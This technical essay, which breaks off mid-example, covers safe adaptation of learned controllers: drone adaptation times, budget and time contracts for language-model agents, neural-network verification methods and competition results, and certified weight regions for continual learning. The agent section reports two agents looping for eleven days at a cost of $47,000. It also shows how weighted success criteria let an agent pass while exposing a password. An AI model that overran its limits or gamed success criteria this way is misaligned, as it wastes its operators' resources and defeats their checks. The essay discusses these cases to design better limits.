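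### Measured adaptation times

Published adaptation times for robots range from milliseconds to an hour. The times below were all observed in experiments, and none is a guaranteed upper limit.

Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, increased a quadrotor's weight from 190 to 260 grams and flew it in the wind from a fan. A workstation kept correcting a model of the drone's motion and used it to retrain the controller every 5 seconds. The drone needed two or three updates to compensate, which took about 10 to 15 seconds of flight. The paper's headline figure of "5 seconds of training" isn't comparable with T_critical because it counts only the computing time for the policy, about 1.5 seconds per update. The simulated hovering tests used eight starting positions. Even if all eight runs had met a deadline, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 31% of such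 runs would miss it.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, report that each adaptation step takes about 9 seconds, 3 for the motion model and 6 for the policy, while the old policy keeps flying the drone. After the researchers added a 60-gram load or clipped the propellers, one update of the model sharply reduced the tracking error. Over about 100 seconds of flight, the drone raised its top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s. It sped up only while its predicted error was small and slowed down otherwise, which resembles the joint clause. However, the error limit is a penalty in the training objective, so it discourages larger errors without ruling them out. As in the study by Pan and colleagues, the computation ran on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, and cameras in the room tracked the drone's position.

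A controller can adapt much faster if its weights stay fixed. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a network with 2,084 weights to imitate 1,000 controllers, each for a different simulated quadrotor. The network adapts to an unfamiliar quadrotor within milliseconds, using an internal memory of recent flight. An invariant on the weights always holds for such a drone, even when its behaviour changes, so the contract has to limit the memory or the actions instead.

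Walking robots have taken longer to recover from damage. In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025), a six-legged robot with 24 joints learned to walk again within an hour of losing one or two legs. The paper cites an earlier method that took less than ten minutes. A robot on the ground can stand still for that long, but a drone would need to land first.

### Time and resource limits for language-model agents

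Agents built on language models can also run for too long. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. The paper's contracts specify an agent's inputs, outputs and permitted tools, a budget for each resource, a time limit, success criteria and conditions for stopping. The resources include money, web searches and tokens (the words or word parts that the model reads and writes). A contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled.

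A contract is fulfilled only if enough success criteria are met before any limit is reached, so it has the joint form that ML-C1 lacks. But because the criteria are weighted and summed, an agent can succeed without meeting all of them. If "tests pass" counts 0.7, "no passwords exposed" counts 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7, an agent that passes the tests but exposes a password can still succeed. Essential conditions should therefore be kept separate from the sum.

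An agent that delegates work divides its budget among sub-agents, whose shares must not add up to more than the total. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15% and dividing the rest equally, in proportion to expected difficulty, or by negotiation. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and difficulties of 3, 2 and 1, the sub-agents get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. Unused tokens go back into a shared pool. Time limits add up only when sub-agents run in sequence, so three sub-agents with a minute each need only one minute in total if they run in parallel.

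In the largest experiment, agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems. Agents with contracts used 90% fewer tokens on average, but solved 37 problems, compared with 42 without them. The drop in problems solved wasn't statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a real loss. The contract combined a token limit, fewer rounds of revision and reminders of the remaining budget, so the experiment doesn't show which saved the tokens.

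Another experiment gave a model 50 logic puzzles. It solved 70% with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning, and 86% with a 90-second limit and medium reasoning. The difference is almost entirely due to timeouts, which fell from 26% to 10%. Among the puzzles it finished in time, the model solved about 95% under both settings. The average time under the 30-second limit was 6.9 seconds, even though 26% of attempts hit the limit. That average can't include the full length of those attempts, so a deadline based on it would be far too short.

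In a third experiment, three agents researched 50 topics. Ye and Tan report that the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total budget, but one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor receives a call's token count only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but not shorten the current one. Time limits have the same weakness. With a 60-second limit, a 40-second call that starts at second 59 ends at second 99. Ye and Tan acknowledge that stopping a call midway would require support from the model's provider.

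Until providers offer this, the engineer can leave room for one more call. If a call can use at most 8,000 tokens, including what the model reads, an agent with a budget of 40,000 should not start another call once it has used more than 32,000. To enforce a time limit, the program can stop waiting at the deadline, but it may then have no usable answer and have to go straight to its timeout response.

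## Proving an invariant for a neural network, and why it is hard

The swarm's ten-second budget left one second for checking new weights. That is enough for some invariants, but others may take more than a day. A drone can check that an update stays under the norm limit of 0.0001 by subtracting the old weights from the new ones and computing a norm. It can check the braking command at one speed and distance by running the network once. But the collision contract requires full braking at every speed and distance in the danger zone. There are infinitely many such combinations, so the engineer needs a proof that covers the whole set of inputs. For the drone to keep learning without a new proof after each update, the proof must also cover a set of weights.

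A verifier is a program that produces such proofs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes its task as a search for an input, within a given set, that leads to a forbidden output. The verifier finds such an input (a counterexample), proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

The input sets usually have flat sides, but the danger zone has a curved edge, which at speed v lies at a measured distance of 0.1v² + 0.2v + 3.1 metres. The engineer can cover the zone with 15 rectangles, one for each 1 m/s of speed. The rectangle for 10 to 11 m/s has to reach 17.4 metres, where the zone ends at 11 m/s. At 10 m/s the zone ends at 15.1 metres, so a network that passes may have to brake up to 2.3 metres earlier than the contract requires. Narrower rectangles reduce this gap but require more proofs.

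### Interval bound propagation

Most verifiers are designed for networks whose neurons compute relu(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is active when z is positive and outputs z. When z is negative, it is inactive and outputs 0. As long as no neuron switches between these two phases, the whole network is a linear function.

Interval bound propagation starts from the range of each input and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. A positive weight scales a range, a negative weight also swaps its ends, and ReLU replaces any negative end with 0. This takes little more work than running the network twice, and the true output always lies within the final range, though that range may be much too wide.

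A network that computes relu(x) − relu(x) for x between 1 and 2 always outputs 0. Each term lies between 1 and 2, so interval propagation puts the difference between 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 − 1 = 1. The bounds are loose because interval propagation doesn't track that both terms contain the same x.

The problem in this artificial-looking example also arises with NP-C2, because NP-C2 compares a network's outputs for the same input before and after learning. Suppose the old brake command is 2·relu(x) and the new one is 2.01·relu(x). For x between 1 and 2, they differ by at most 0.02, but interval propagation gives a bound of 2.02.

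Splitting the input range gives tighter bounds. If x is between 1 and 1.5, or between 1.5 and 2, the computed range of relu(x) − relu(x) is −0.5 to 0.5. Ten equal pieces narrow it to −0.1 to 0.1. No finite number of pieces gives exactly 0, but ten are enough for a contract that allows an error of 0.1. With five inputs and ten pieces for each, however, there are 100,000 boxes to check.

### Linear relaxation

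CROWN and its successors keep track of x by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. For x between 1 and 2, both neurons are active, so relu(x) is exactly x, and the method gets the correct output, x − x = 0, without any splitting.

Bounding a neuron with lines loses precision when the neuron may be either active or inactive. For x between −1 and 2, relu(x) has a kink at 0. The verifier bounds it from above by the line through its two end points, (2/3)(x + 1), and from below by a line through the origin, such as (2/3)x. The largest difference between the two terms is (2/3)(x + 1) − (2/3)x = 2/3, so the output lies between −2/3 and 2/3, whereas interval propagation gives the wider range of −2 to 2.

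Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid for the lower line, but a slope of 1 widens the result to between −1 and 1. The α-CROWN version adjusts these slopes automatically to get the tightest result it can.

### Branch and bound

To remove the remaining error, the verifier splits the problem at the kink. If x is between −1 and 0, both neurons output 0. If x is between 0 and 2, both output x. The difference is 0 in both cases, which completes the proof.

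In a larger network, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem into two branches, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. It then computes new bounds for each branch. If the bounds rule out a violation, that branch is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits on another neuron. Thirty undecided neurons have about a billion combinations of active and inactive states, so the method is practical only if most branches finish early.

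Some combinations of active and inactive neurons are impossible. In the example, one neuron can't be active while the other is inactive, because both receive the same x. Elsaleh and colleagues store such conflicts and reuse them when they next verify the same network on a narrower set of inputs. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

### Constraint solving

Another approach treats the network as a list of equations and inequalities. Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a solver that does this in *Reluplex* (2017). It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture for controllers. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a mismatch between a neuron's input and output and repairs it later.

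Suppose we ask whether relu(x) − relu(x) can reach 0.1 for x between −1 and 2. The solver treats the two terms as separate variables, y₁ and y₂, and might start with x = 1, y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.9. These values satisfy the linear constraints, but y₂ should equal relu(1) = 1. Correcting y₂ makes the difference 0, and raising y₁ to 1.1 to restore the difference violates y₁ = relu(x). When repairs keep failing, the solver splits the problem into the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, finds a contradiction in each, and concludes that the output never reaches 0.1. It can often finish without splitting on most of a network's neurons.

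### Letting the weights vary

Now suppose the network computes a·relu(x) − b·relu(x), and learning may move a and b anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. For x between 1 and 2, interval propagation gives bounds of −1.3 to 1.3. Splitting the range of x tightens these toward ±0.4, but no further, because the network outputs 0.4 when a = 1.1, b = 0.9 and x = 2. If the invariant allows at most 0.1, tighter bounds can't prove it, so the engineer has to restrict the weights, here to between 0.975 and 1.025.

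Splitting the weights' ranges doesn't scale. The danger zone has two inputs, but a controller may have 10,000 weights, and halving each weight's range once produces 2 to the power of 10,000 pieces. Weights in successive layers also multiply each other. If a signal of 1 passes through ten neurons in a row, each with a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, it can come out anywhere between 0.35 and 2.59. These products also make the problem hard for constraint solvers, because the equations remain nonlinear even when every neuron's phase is known. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) call finding the largest safe region of weights intractable and use interval bounds to certify simpler, smaller regions.

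Another option, which takes less computation, is to prove the property for the current weights with a margin, so that it still holds after small changes to them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) bounds how much changing the weights can affect the output of certain networks with one hidden layer. If their inputs lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds 2 in size, changing a hidden neuron's weight by some amount changes the output by at most twice that amount.

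Suppose a drone had such a network with 1,000 learning weights in the hidden layer. An update of norm 0.0001 could change the weights by at most 0.0032 in total, and so the output by at most 0.0063. A proof with a margin of 0.2 would then hold for 31 updates, or 0.6 seconds.

### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But no known method can find a counterexample, or rule one out, in a reasonable time for every network. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists consider hard.

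Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why verification is hard. The puzzle is to make each letter true or false so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", holds. In Soltanalian's construction, each letter is an input between 0 and 1, and each clause gets four neurons. Together, these neurons add 1/3 to the output if at least one of the clause's three parts is true, and nothing otherwise. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the best choice of true and false. With 60 clauses, the output can therefore reach 20 if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that always answered quickly would solve every such puzzle quickly.

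This result concerns the hardest networks, and an engineer's own network may be easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of 100 logic puzzles of this type, converted into networks with up to 100 inputs. Four verifiers solved all of them.

Hard cases do not always depend on finely tuned weights, so the small random changes of learning may not remove them. Soltanalian shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, even if random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 changes every weight. The theorem leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to verify.

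### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 tested 13 verifiers on 3,373 instances in its main track. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics card. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, solving 94% of the instances. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won the previous year, solving 2,575 instances from a smaller collection of benchmarks.

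| Benchmark (2026) | Weights per network | Property | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | A simulated quadrotor's controller is stable | about 27 s | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advisories for avoiding aircraft collisions are correct | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | up to 76,000 | Slight changes to an image don't change its classification | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
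| CIFAR-100 | up to 3.8 million | The same | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | not stated | The same | about 6 min | 38 of 60 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | The same, with changes to between one and all of the pixels | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. If only a few pixels can change, most neurons stay in one phase even in a huge network, so the verifier has few neurons to split. The vision transformers in the ViT benchmark are much smaller, but they contain multiplications and other operations that are hard to bound with straight lines. The percentages also depend on how researchers chose the instances. For ViT, they removed instances that a simple method could prove and those for which they had found a counterexample.

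Finding counterexamples is much easier than proving that none exist. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample by following the slope of the network's output and then attempts a proof by linear relaxation without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many.

ACAS Xu is the closest match to the drone's braking network. Its networks have 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. In 2026 the competition winner solved most cases within about three seconds. This is fast enough for an engineer who approves a new version once a week, but too slow for a drone that updates its weights 50 times a second.

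### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and may contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 955 wrong answers from one new tool, 94 from another and one from the winning tool. The 955 came largely from a last-minute bug that corrupted the tool's counterexamples. Such errors are easy to catch by running the network on each supposed counterexample.

A false proof is more dangerous and harder to notice. The organisers don't know the right answer to most instances, so they accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. Because no tool found a counterexample, ACT received full marks. It may have a better method for these networks, but it also gave seven wrong answers out of 72 on another benchmark. Ladner and colleagues warn that the ViT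 benchmark may not reveal false proofs, since its designers removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples.

A different benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed so that ordinary searches miss them. The winner found 45 of them and SuperSimple found none. Failing to find a violation is therefore weak evidence that none exists. SobolBox, another entry, nevertheless reports a property as proved when the outputs it has sampled and optimised stay within the limits. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 or 437 wrong answers from SobolBox, depending on the numerical tolerance they allowed.

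The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances without a recorded error, although its developers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make it matter less who or what wrote the verifier.

### Describing what a camera sees

A verifier can prove a property only if its users can state it formally. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) pointed out limits in the standard language for stating such properties. The 2026 version of the language allows one property to refer to several networks, as NP-C2 requires. But no specification language contains a formula for "all camera images that show a tree 10 metres away".

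The usual substitute starts from a recorded image and lets every pixel vary slightly, for instance by 1/255 of its full range. This covers some sensor noise but not the same tree in different light or from another angle.

The MetaRoom benchmark instead calculates how each pixel changes as the camera moves through a mapped room. In its examples, the camera moves up to 0.01 millimetres or rotates up to 0.00025 degrees in either direction. The winner solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 instances. But a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 0.01 millimetres in a microsecond, and an engineer would need 50,000 ranges of this size to cover each metre of a single straight path.

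A third approach adds a second network that generates images. In the cGAN benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The winning verifier solved 20 of 21 instances.

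This comes close to the clause that a drone's distance estimate must be within 1 metre of the truth. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it excludes fog if the generator never produces foggy images. The engineer still needs statistical evidence that the generated images resemble those the camera will capture, and that evidence is limited by the data behind it.

### Lipschitz constants

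The limits on how much the swarm's policy can change depend on Lipschitz constants, which Bychkov estimated at 5 and 3. Computing such a constant exactly can be as hard as verification. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that computing the constant of a two-layer ReLU network with respect to its inputs is NP-hard. For three layers, even estimating it to within a fixed factor is NP-hard.

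Simpler networks aren't necessarily easier to verify. According to *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026), no fast method can guarantee an estimate of the Lipschitz constant within about 4.5% of its true value, even for deep networks with one input and one output, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) extends hardness results to networks whose output is a convex function of the input.

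A quick upper bound multiplies the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the most it can stretch a vector. Take a network that computes

0.1·relu(3x₁) + 3·relu(0.1x₂)

The first layer can stretch a vector by a factor of 3, and so can the second, to two decimal places. Multiplying these factors gives an upper bound of 9 on the network's Lipschitz constant. But the first layer stretches x₁ and shrinks x₂, while the second does the reverse. When both neurons are active, the output is 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂, so the true constant is about 0.42 and the bound is about 21 times that.

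These errors compound with depth. If each of ten layers overestimates by a factor of 2, the final bound is about 1,000 times too high. For the swarm, a bound 21 times as high would raise the limit on policy change in one coordination cycle from 0.15 to a meaningless 3.15. Linear relaxation and branch and bound can give tighter constants for a limited range of inputs, but they bring back the heavy computation that verification requires.

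### Rounding

Many proofs treat weights and signals as real numbers, but a drone's chip rounds after each operation. In real arithmetic, (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 equals x. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, it equals 0 when x = 1, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Few networks contain such large numbers, but even small rounding errors can push an output past its limit if it is already close.

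Kaulen and colleagues observed counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. For 2026, the organisers fixed which software evaluates the network. If a counterexample broke the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001 in the output, the tool that found it kept its points, but the result didn't count against a tool that had proved the property. This rule is sensible for a competition, but an engineer can't be so lenient, because the drone acts on the rounded output.

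One remedy is to prove a stricter bound than the contract requires. If the contract requires a braking command of at least 5 m/s² and rounding can change the command by at most 0.001 m/s², the engineer proves that the command is at least 5.001 m/s² before rounding error. This requires a reliable bound on the rounding error for the drone's own chip and software.

The alternative is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight general software verifiers on network code written in C. The largest networks in its collection have 170,000 weights, compared with 138 million in VNN-COMP.

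### The network and the physical world

A correct proof about the braking network establishes only what the network commands. Whether the drone stops also depends on its brakes and on the sequence of states that each command leads to. Properties of a network together with the system it controls are called closed-loop properties. VNN-COMP mainly covers properties of the network alone, and Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for closed-loop properties.

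Loose bounds can grow rapidly when they are propagated step by step through a closed loop. The fixed speed controller adds 0.2(r − v) to the speed every second. Suppose the target r is 12 m/s and the drone starts at between 10 and 11 m/s. After one second its speed is between 10.4 and 11.2, and it keeps approaching 12. Interval propagation treats the two appearances of v in v + 0.2(r − v) as unrelated and returns 10.2 to 11.4. The computed range widens by 20% every second, while the true range narrows by 20%. After 11 seconds the computed upper bound is 15.6 m/s, above the speed limit of 15, although the drone never exceeds 12.

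An invariant avoids the long calculation because, by Hoare's rule, the engineer only has to prove that one step preserves it. The bounds for that step still have to be tight enough. When the speed v and the target r are both between 0 and 15, interval propagation bounds the next speed between −3 and 18, which is too loose to prove the limit. Linear relaxation combines the two appearances of v into 0.8v + 0.2r, which gives the exact bounds, 0 and 15.

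To prove such a step for a learned controller, researchers can include a model of the system's motion in the network they verify. The cersyve benchmark combines the controller and this model with a learned function that marks states as safe. The verifier must show that every state marked as safe meets the safety constraints and leads to another state marked as safe. The winning verifier proved this in six of the 12 instances and found counterexamples in the other six.

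LSNC-ReLU does something similar for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The property concerns an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease shows that the drone settles into stable flight. To keep the problem manageable, the designers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The winner and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool solved more than nine. Applying such a proof to a real quadrotor requires a limit on how far its motion can differ from the network's predictions, including in wind and with worn propellers.

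## Certifying in advance a region of weights in which every update is safe

A drone that updates its weights 50 times a second can't wait for a verifier after each update. The engineer can instead do the slow proof once, before take-off, for a whole region of weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. In flight, the learning rule can propose any update, and the drone then resets any weight that has passed a limit to that limit.

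For the learning speed controller, the box was the interval from 0 to 1. For a real network, a computer has to search for the box and prove that every set of weights in it meets the contract. The guarantee then holds for any learning rule, including Hebbian updates and reinforcement learning, and for any data, even if a sensor is faulty or an attacker chooses the training data. With 10,000 weights, checking each update takes 20,000 comparisons, which a drone's computer can do in almost no time.

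Weights can also change for reasons unrelated to learning. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists deliberate bit flips, transient hardware faults and rounding to fewer digits. The certificate still holds after such a change if every weight stays inside the box. If the drone clips the weights again just before using them, it also brings back any weight that has left the box, as long as the stored limits are intact.

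### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a safe region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set T of weights that contains the current weights and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ measures how badly the network with weights θ′ does on input x when the right answer is y, E is the average over all examples that may occur in the task, and δ is the limit on that average. In the experiments, φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so δ = 0.1 limits the error rate to 10%.

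A domain that contains only the current weights satisfies this definition but forbids all learning. The goal is therefore to find the largest domain, since a larger one can only improve the best result available on a new task. The method restricts the search to simple shapes, mostly boxes, and bounds the errors by interval propagation.

Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two weights in a row, a and b, which both equal 1 now. The contract requires an output of at least 0.81. If a may fall by at most p and b by at most q, the allowed weights form a box, and the lowest output in it is (1 − p)(1 − q). The box with the largest area that meets the contract has p = q = 0.1, which gives a lowest output of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If an update would set a to 0.85 and leave b at 1, the drone raises a to 0.9, although the output would have been an acceptable 0.85. A box always excludes some safe weights.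 A different box, with p = 0.15 and q = 0.047, would have allowed this update but let b fall by less.

### Searching for the box

With N examples standing in for the whole task, the problem becomes

maximise size(T) subject to (1/N) Σ φ_IBP(T, xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ δ

where φ_IBP is the upper limit that interval propagation gives for φ. For a classifier, the sum counts the examples that some weights in the box might get wrong, as far as the intervals can tell. Computing the intervals takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.

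The primal-dual procedure combines the goal and the constraint into one quantity:

L = size(T) + λ(δ − measured bound)

The number λ acts as a price on errors. The computer alternates between two adjustments. If the measured bound exceeds δ, it raises λ, and otherwise it lowers λ, though never below 0. Then it moves the edges of the box in the direction that increases L. In the two-weight example, a box with p = q = 0.2 allows an output of 0.64, so the price rises and the box shrinks. At p = q = 0.05 the lowest output is about 0.90, so the price falls and the box grows again. (The update rules printed in the paper have both signs reversed for this L. Anyone who implements them literally will shrink the box.)

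The search can't use the gradient of accuracy, because accuracy jumps when an answer flips from right to wrong. It uses the probability that the network assigns to the right answer instead. This probability is only a proxy for accuracy, and the last step of the search may overshoot the limit, so a separate calculation at the end bounds the actual accuracy and serves as the only certificate.

A larger box isn't always more useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but boxes from early in the search gave the best results on the next task. The later boxes had grown along weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task had almost no room left to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes along the way and certify each of them. After an update, the learner can use the nearest box or the one that gives the lowest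 error on the new data.

The search works better with some data from the next task. In a test with handwritten digits, a network confined to an ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on the second task. Fixing the 5% of weights most important to the first task raised this to 39%. Using some data from the second task to instead fix the 82.5% of weights that mattered least to the second task gave 73%. Results varied widely between runs. A drone's engineer rarely has data from the unexpected situations the drone will face, but simulated wind and fog could serve as a substitute.

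### Boxes for successive tasks

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced the forerunner of this method, InterContiNet, to stop networks from forgetting old tasks. For each task, InterContiNet first trains the weights within the previous task's box. It then takes the widest intervals that fit around those weights inside that box and shrinks them until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. These intervals form the new box. Each box lies inside the last one, so the final weights satisfy the guarantee for every task.

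Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a box for each task separately and use the overlap. If the first task allows a weight between 0.9 and 1.3 and the second allows 1.1 to 1.5, the drone keeps it between 1.1 and 1.3. The overlap contains the current weights as long as they meet both specifications, but it never grows, so learning may eventually stop.

Storing some old data avoids this. When the network makes too little progress, the computer can calculate a new box around the current weights and check it against stored examples from all earlier tasks. The new box may include weights that the old one excluded.

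A later method, *HINT* (2024), uses a second network to generate the intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues object that the method isn't strictly sound, because nothing firmly constrains how that second network's weights change.

### What a sample can prove

The definition concerns every input the task may present, but the engineer has only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the necessary correction for errors scored between 0 and 1. With N independent examples and a permitted failure probability β, the engineer needs

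measured bound ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square-root correction is 0.039, so the measured bound must be at most 6.1% to certify an error rate of at most 10%. With 100 examples, the correction is 0.122, so even a measured bound of 0% can't certify a 10% limit. With 10,000 examples, the correction falls to 0.012.

The examples have to be independent. A thousand video frames from 20 flights show much the same trees, and in the worst case they count as only 20 independent examples, which makes the correction 0.27. Recomputing a box from stored data also has limited precision. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues draw 200 stored examples per task for this, which gives a correction of 0.087.

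A box should be certified on different data from the data used to shape it. Suppose the search widens a box until the bound measured on 1,000 examples reaches 6.1%. The box will have grown mostly in directions that don't harm those examples, so the bound may be much higher on fresh ones. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't limit this gap, because it applies to a box chosen independently of the examples. With only one example, the search could produce an enormous box on which the network gets almost everything else wrong.

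Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for examples held out from training, but their pseudocode uses the same data to train the network and build the box. InterContiNet's guarantees also apply to the training set, a limitation that Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer can solve this by splitting the data into three parts, one to train the network, one to shape the box and one to certify it. Using the last part to certify ten saved boxes at once raises the correction for 1,000 examples from 0.039 to 0.051.

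No such split is necessary for one given input, because interval propagation gives valid limits for every set of weights in the region, however the region was obtained. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) relies on this. Its region depends on the training data, because it has to contain every model that training could have produced if up to k examples had been different. For a fixed test input, the intervals limit how much the errors of any two of these models can differ. The engineer needs fresh data only to generalise from tested inputs to untested ones.

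### Guaranteed and actual accuracy

Tests of these methods usually split a standard image dataset into a sequence of tasks. Split-MNIST, for example, divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, which the network learns one after another. In the easiest version, the network is given the pair that each test image comes from. In a harder version, it has to classify the digit as odd or even without being given the pair. In the hardest, it has to identify which of the ten digits the image shows.

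Wołczyk and colleagues compared InterContiNet with several methods that discourage forgetting without ruling it out. The best known is elastic weight consolidation, from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It penalizes changes to each weight, more heavily if the weight mattered more to the old task. Another method, learning without forgetting, trains the network to keep giving its old answers on the new data. The table shows average accuracy over all five pairs at the end of training.

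| Version of Split-MNIST | No protection | Elastic weight consolidation | Learning without forgetting | InterContiNet | All digits learned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair known | 96.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Odd or even | 64.6% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| One of ten digits | 19.0% | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 98.5% |

InterContiNet's 40.7% on the hardest version reflects poor learning more than forgetting. The guarantee was set at 80% of each task's original accuracy. If the network began with 99% on the first pair and kept the guaranteed 79%, it averaged at most about 31% on the other four.

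Guaranteed accuracy can be far below actual accuracy. On images of clothing, the network reached 95.3% on the first task. With the strictest setting in that test, Wołczyk and colleagues could guarantee that this accuracy would never fall below 90.5%. With the loosest setting, the guarantee was under 5%, but actual accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. For the photographs of Split-CIFAR-10, they set the guarantee at a tenth of the original accuracy, which is too low to be useful because guessing between two classes gives 50%.

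Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated the Split-MNIST tests 100 times with a small convolutional network, which scans images for local patterns. Their method's average accuracy on all ten digits was competitive with that of the other methods, and its guarantees left the network more room to learn than those of InterContiNet, whose intervals tended to collapse. Storing 15,000 old examples improved the results further, but that is a quarter of the standard training set and more data than most drones will carry.

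The Split-CIFAR-10 experiment used a much larger network, ResNet18, which was trained on the first task and then had only its final layer tuned. The network again did about as well as with other methods, and better when it had to tell animals from vehicles without knowing the task. There, though, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the unprotected methods achieved in practice. The guarantee covers the worst weights in the box, which learning seldom reaches.

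Tuning only the last layer makes the proof much easier. For one image, the scores of a final linear layer are weighted sums of fixed numbers, so interval propagation gives their exact range. The bound is loose only because it uses the worst weights for each image separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all images.

The tests with language used the same shortcut. Five commercial or open language models turned each comment into a list of numbers, and a single trainable layer decided whether it was hate speech. The researchers trained this layer on one collection of comments, certified a box for it, and then adapted it to five other collections. Staying inside the box often made the layer slightly less accurate on the new data, but in some cases it matched or beat the comparison, a layer that used one of the five models and was adapted with elastic weight consolidation.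 In a similar test, a classifier of English reviews learned to judge whether texts in other languages were positive, neutral or negative. With three of the language models, it did about as well as the comparison. Every certificate was high enough to be informative.

These guarantees apply to the average of the accuracies on each class, so a classifier can't score well by ignoring a rare class. But a rare class makes the guarantee less precise. If only 100 of 1,000 held-out comments are hateful, Hoeffding's inequality gives a correction of 0.065 instead of 0.039. The engineer also needs a new certificate whenever the provider changes the underlying language model, because the proof treats the lists of numbers as fixed.

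The search for a box is fairly quick. It took 13 of the 43 seconds spent training on two Split-MNIST tasks. Training without protection took 16 seconds, and training with InterContiNet took 70.

### Certifying an agent's choices

A limit on average errors is too weak for collision avoidance. In SafeAdapt, Anisimov and colleagues instead certify that an agent chooses a safe action in every dangerous state of a task it has already learned. The engineer provides a rule that labels an action in a given state unsafe if it might lead directly to a forbidden state, and safe otherwise. The computer lists all states with at least one unsafe action, then looks for a box of weights within which the policy's top-ranked action is safe in every listed state. Because the list is complete, no sampling correction is needed.

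The top-ranked action can switch suddenly as the weights change, so the search again needs something smoother. SafeAdapt uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If M actions are safe, a total above M/(1 + M) is enough. Take a state with four actions, of which three are safe. The threshold is then 3/4:

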